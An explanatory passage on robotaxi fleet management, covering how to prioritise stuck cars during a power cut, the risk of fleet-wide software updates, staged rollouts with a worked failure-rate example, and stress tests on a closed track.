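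The company also has to manage the fleet as a whole. In images of the power cut, Smith saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering requests in the order they arrived might have left cars stuck behind one another. An assistant would need to move the car at the front first. A car blocking an emergency vehicle also needs priority, even if its request arrived last.

Software updates can quickly repair a defect shared by a whole fleet. Waymo's recall in November 2026 required only an update, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. But an update can also give every car a new defect overnight. Companies can reduce this risk by updating a few cars first. Suppose a new version makes a car stop in traffic once every 200 hours on average. If 25 cars use it for 20 hours a day, they will run for 1,000 hours in two days and stop about five times, with less than a 1% chance of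 no stops. A fleet of 2,500 cars with the same update would stop about 250 times a day.

This trial would probably miss a defect that appears only in a power cut or when the servers fail. To find one, the company would have to cause those conditions, for example by disconnecting a group of cars on a closed track and flooding its assistants with simulated requests.
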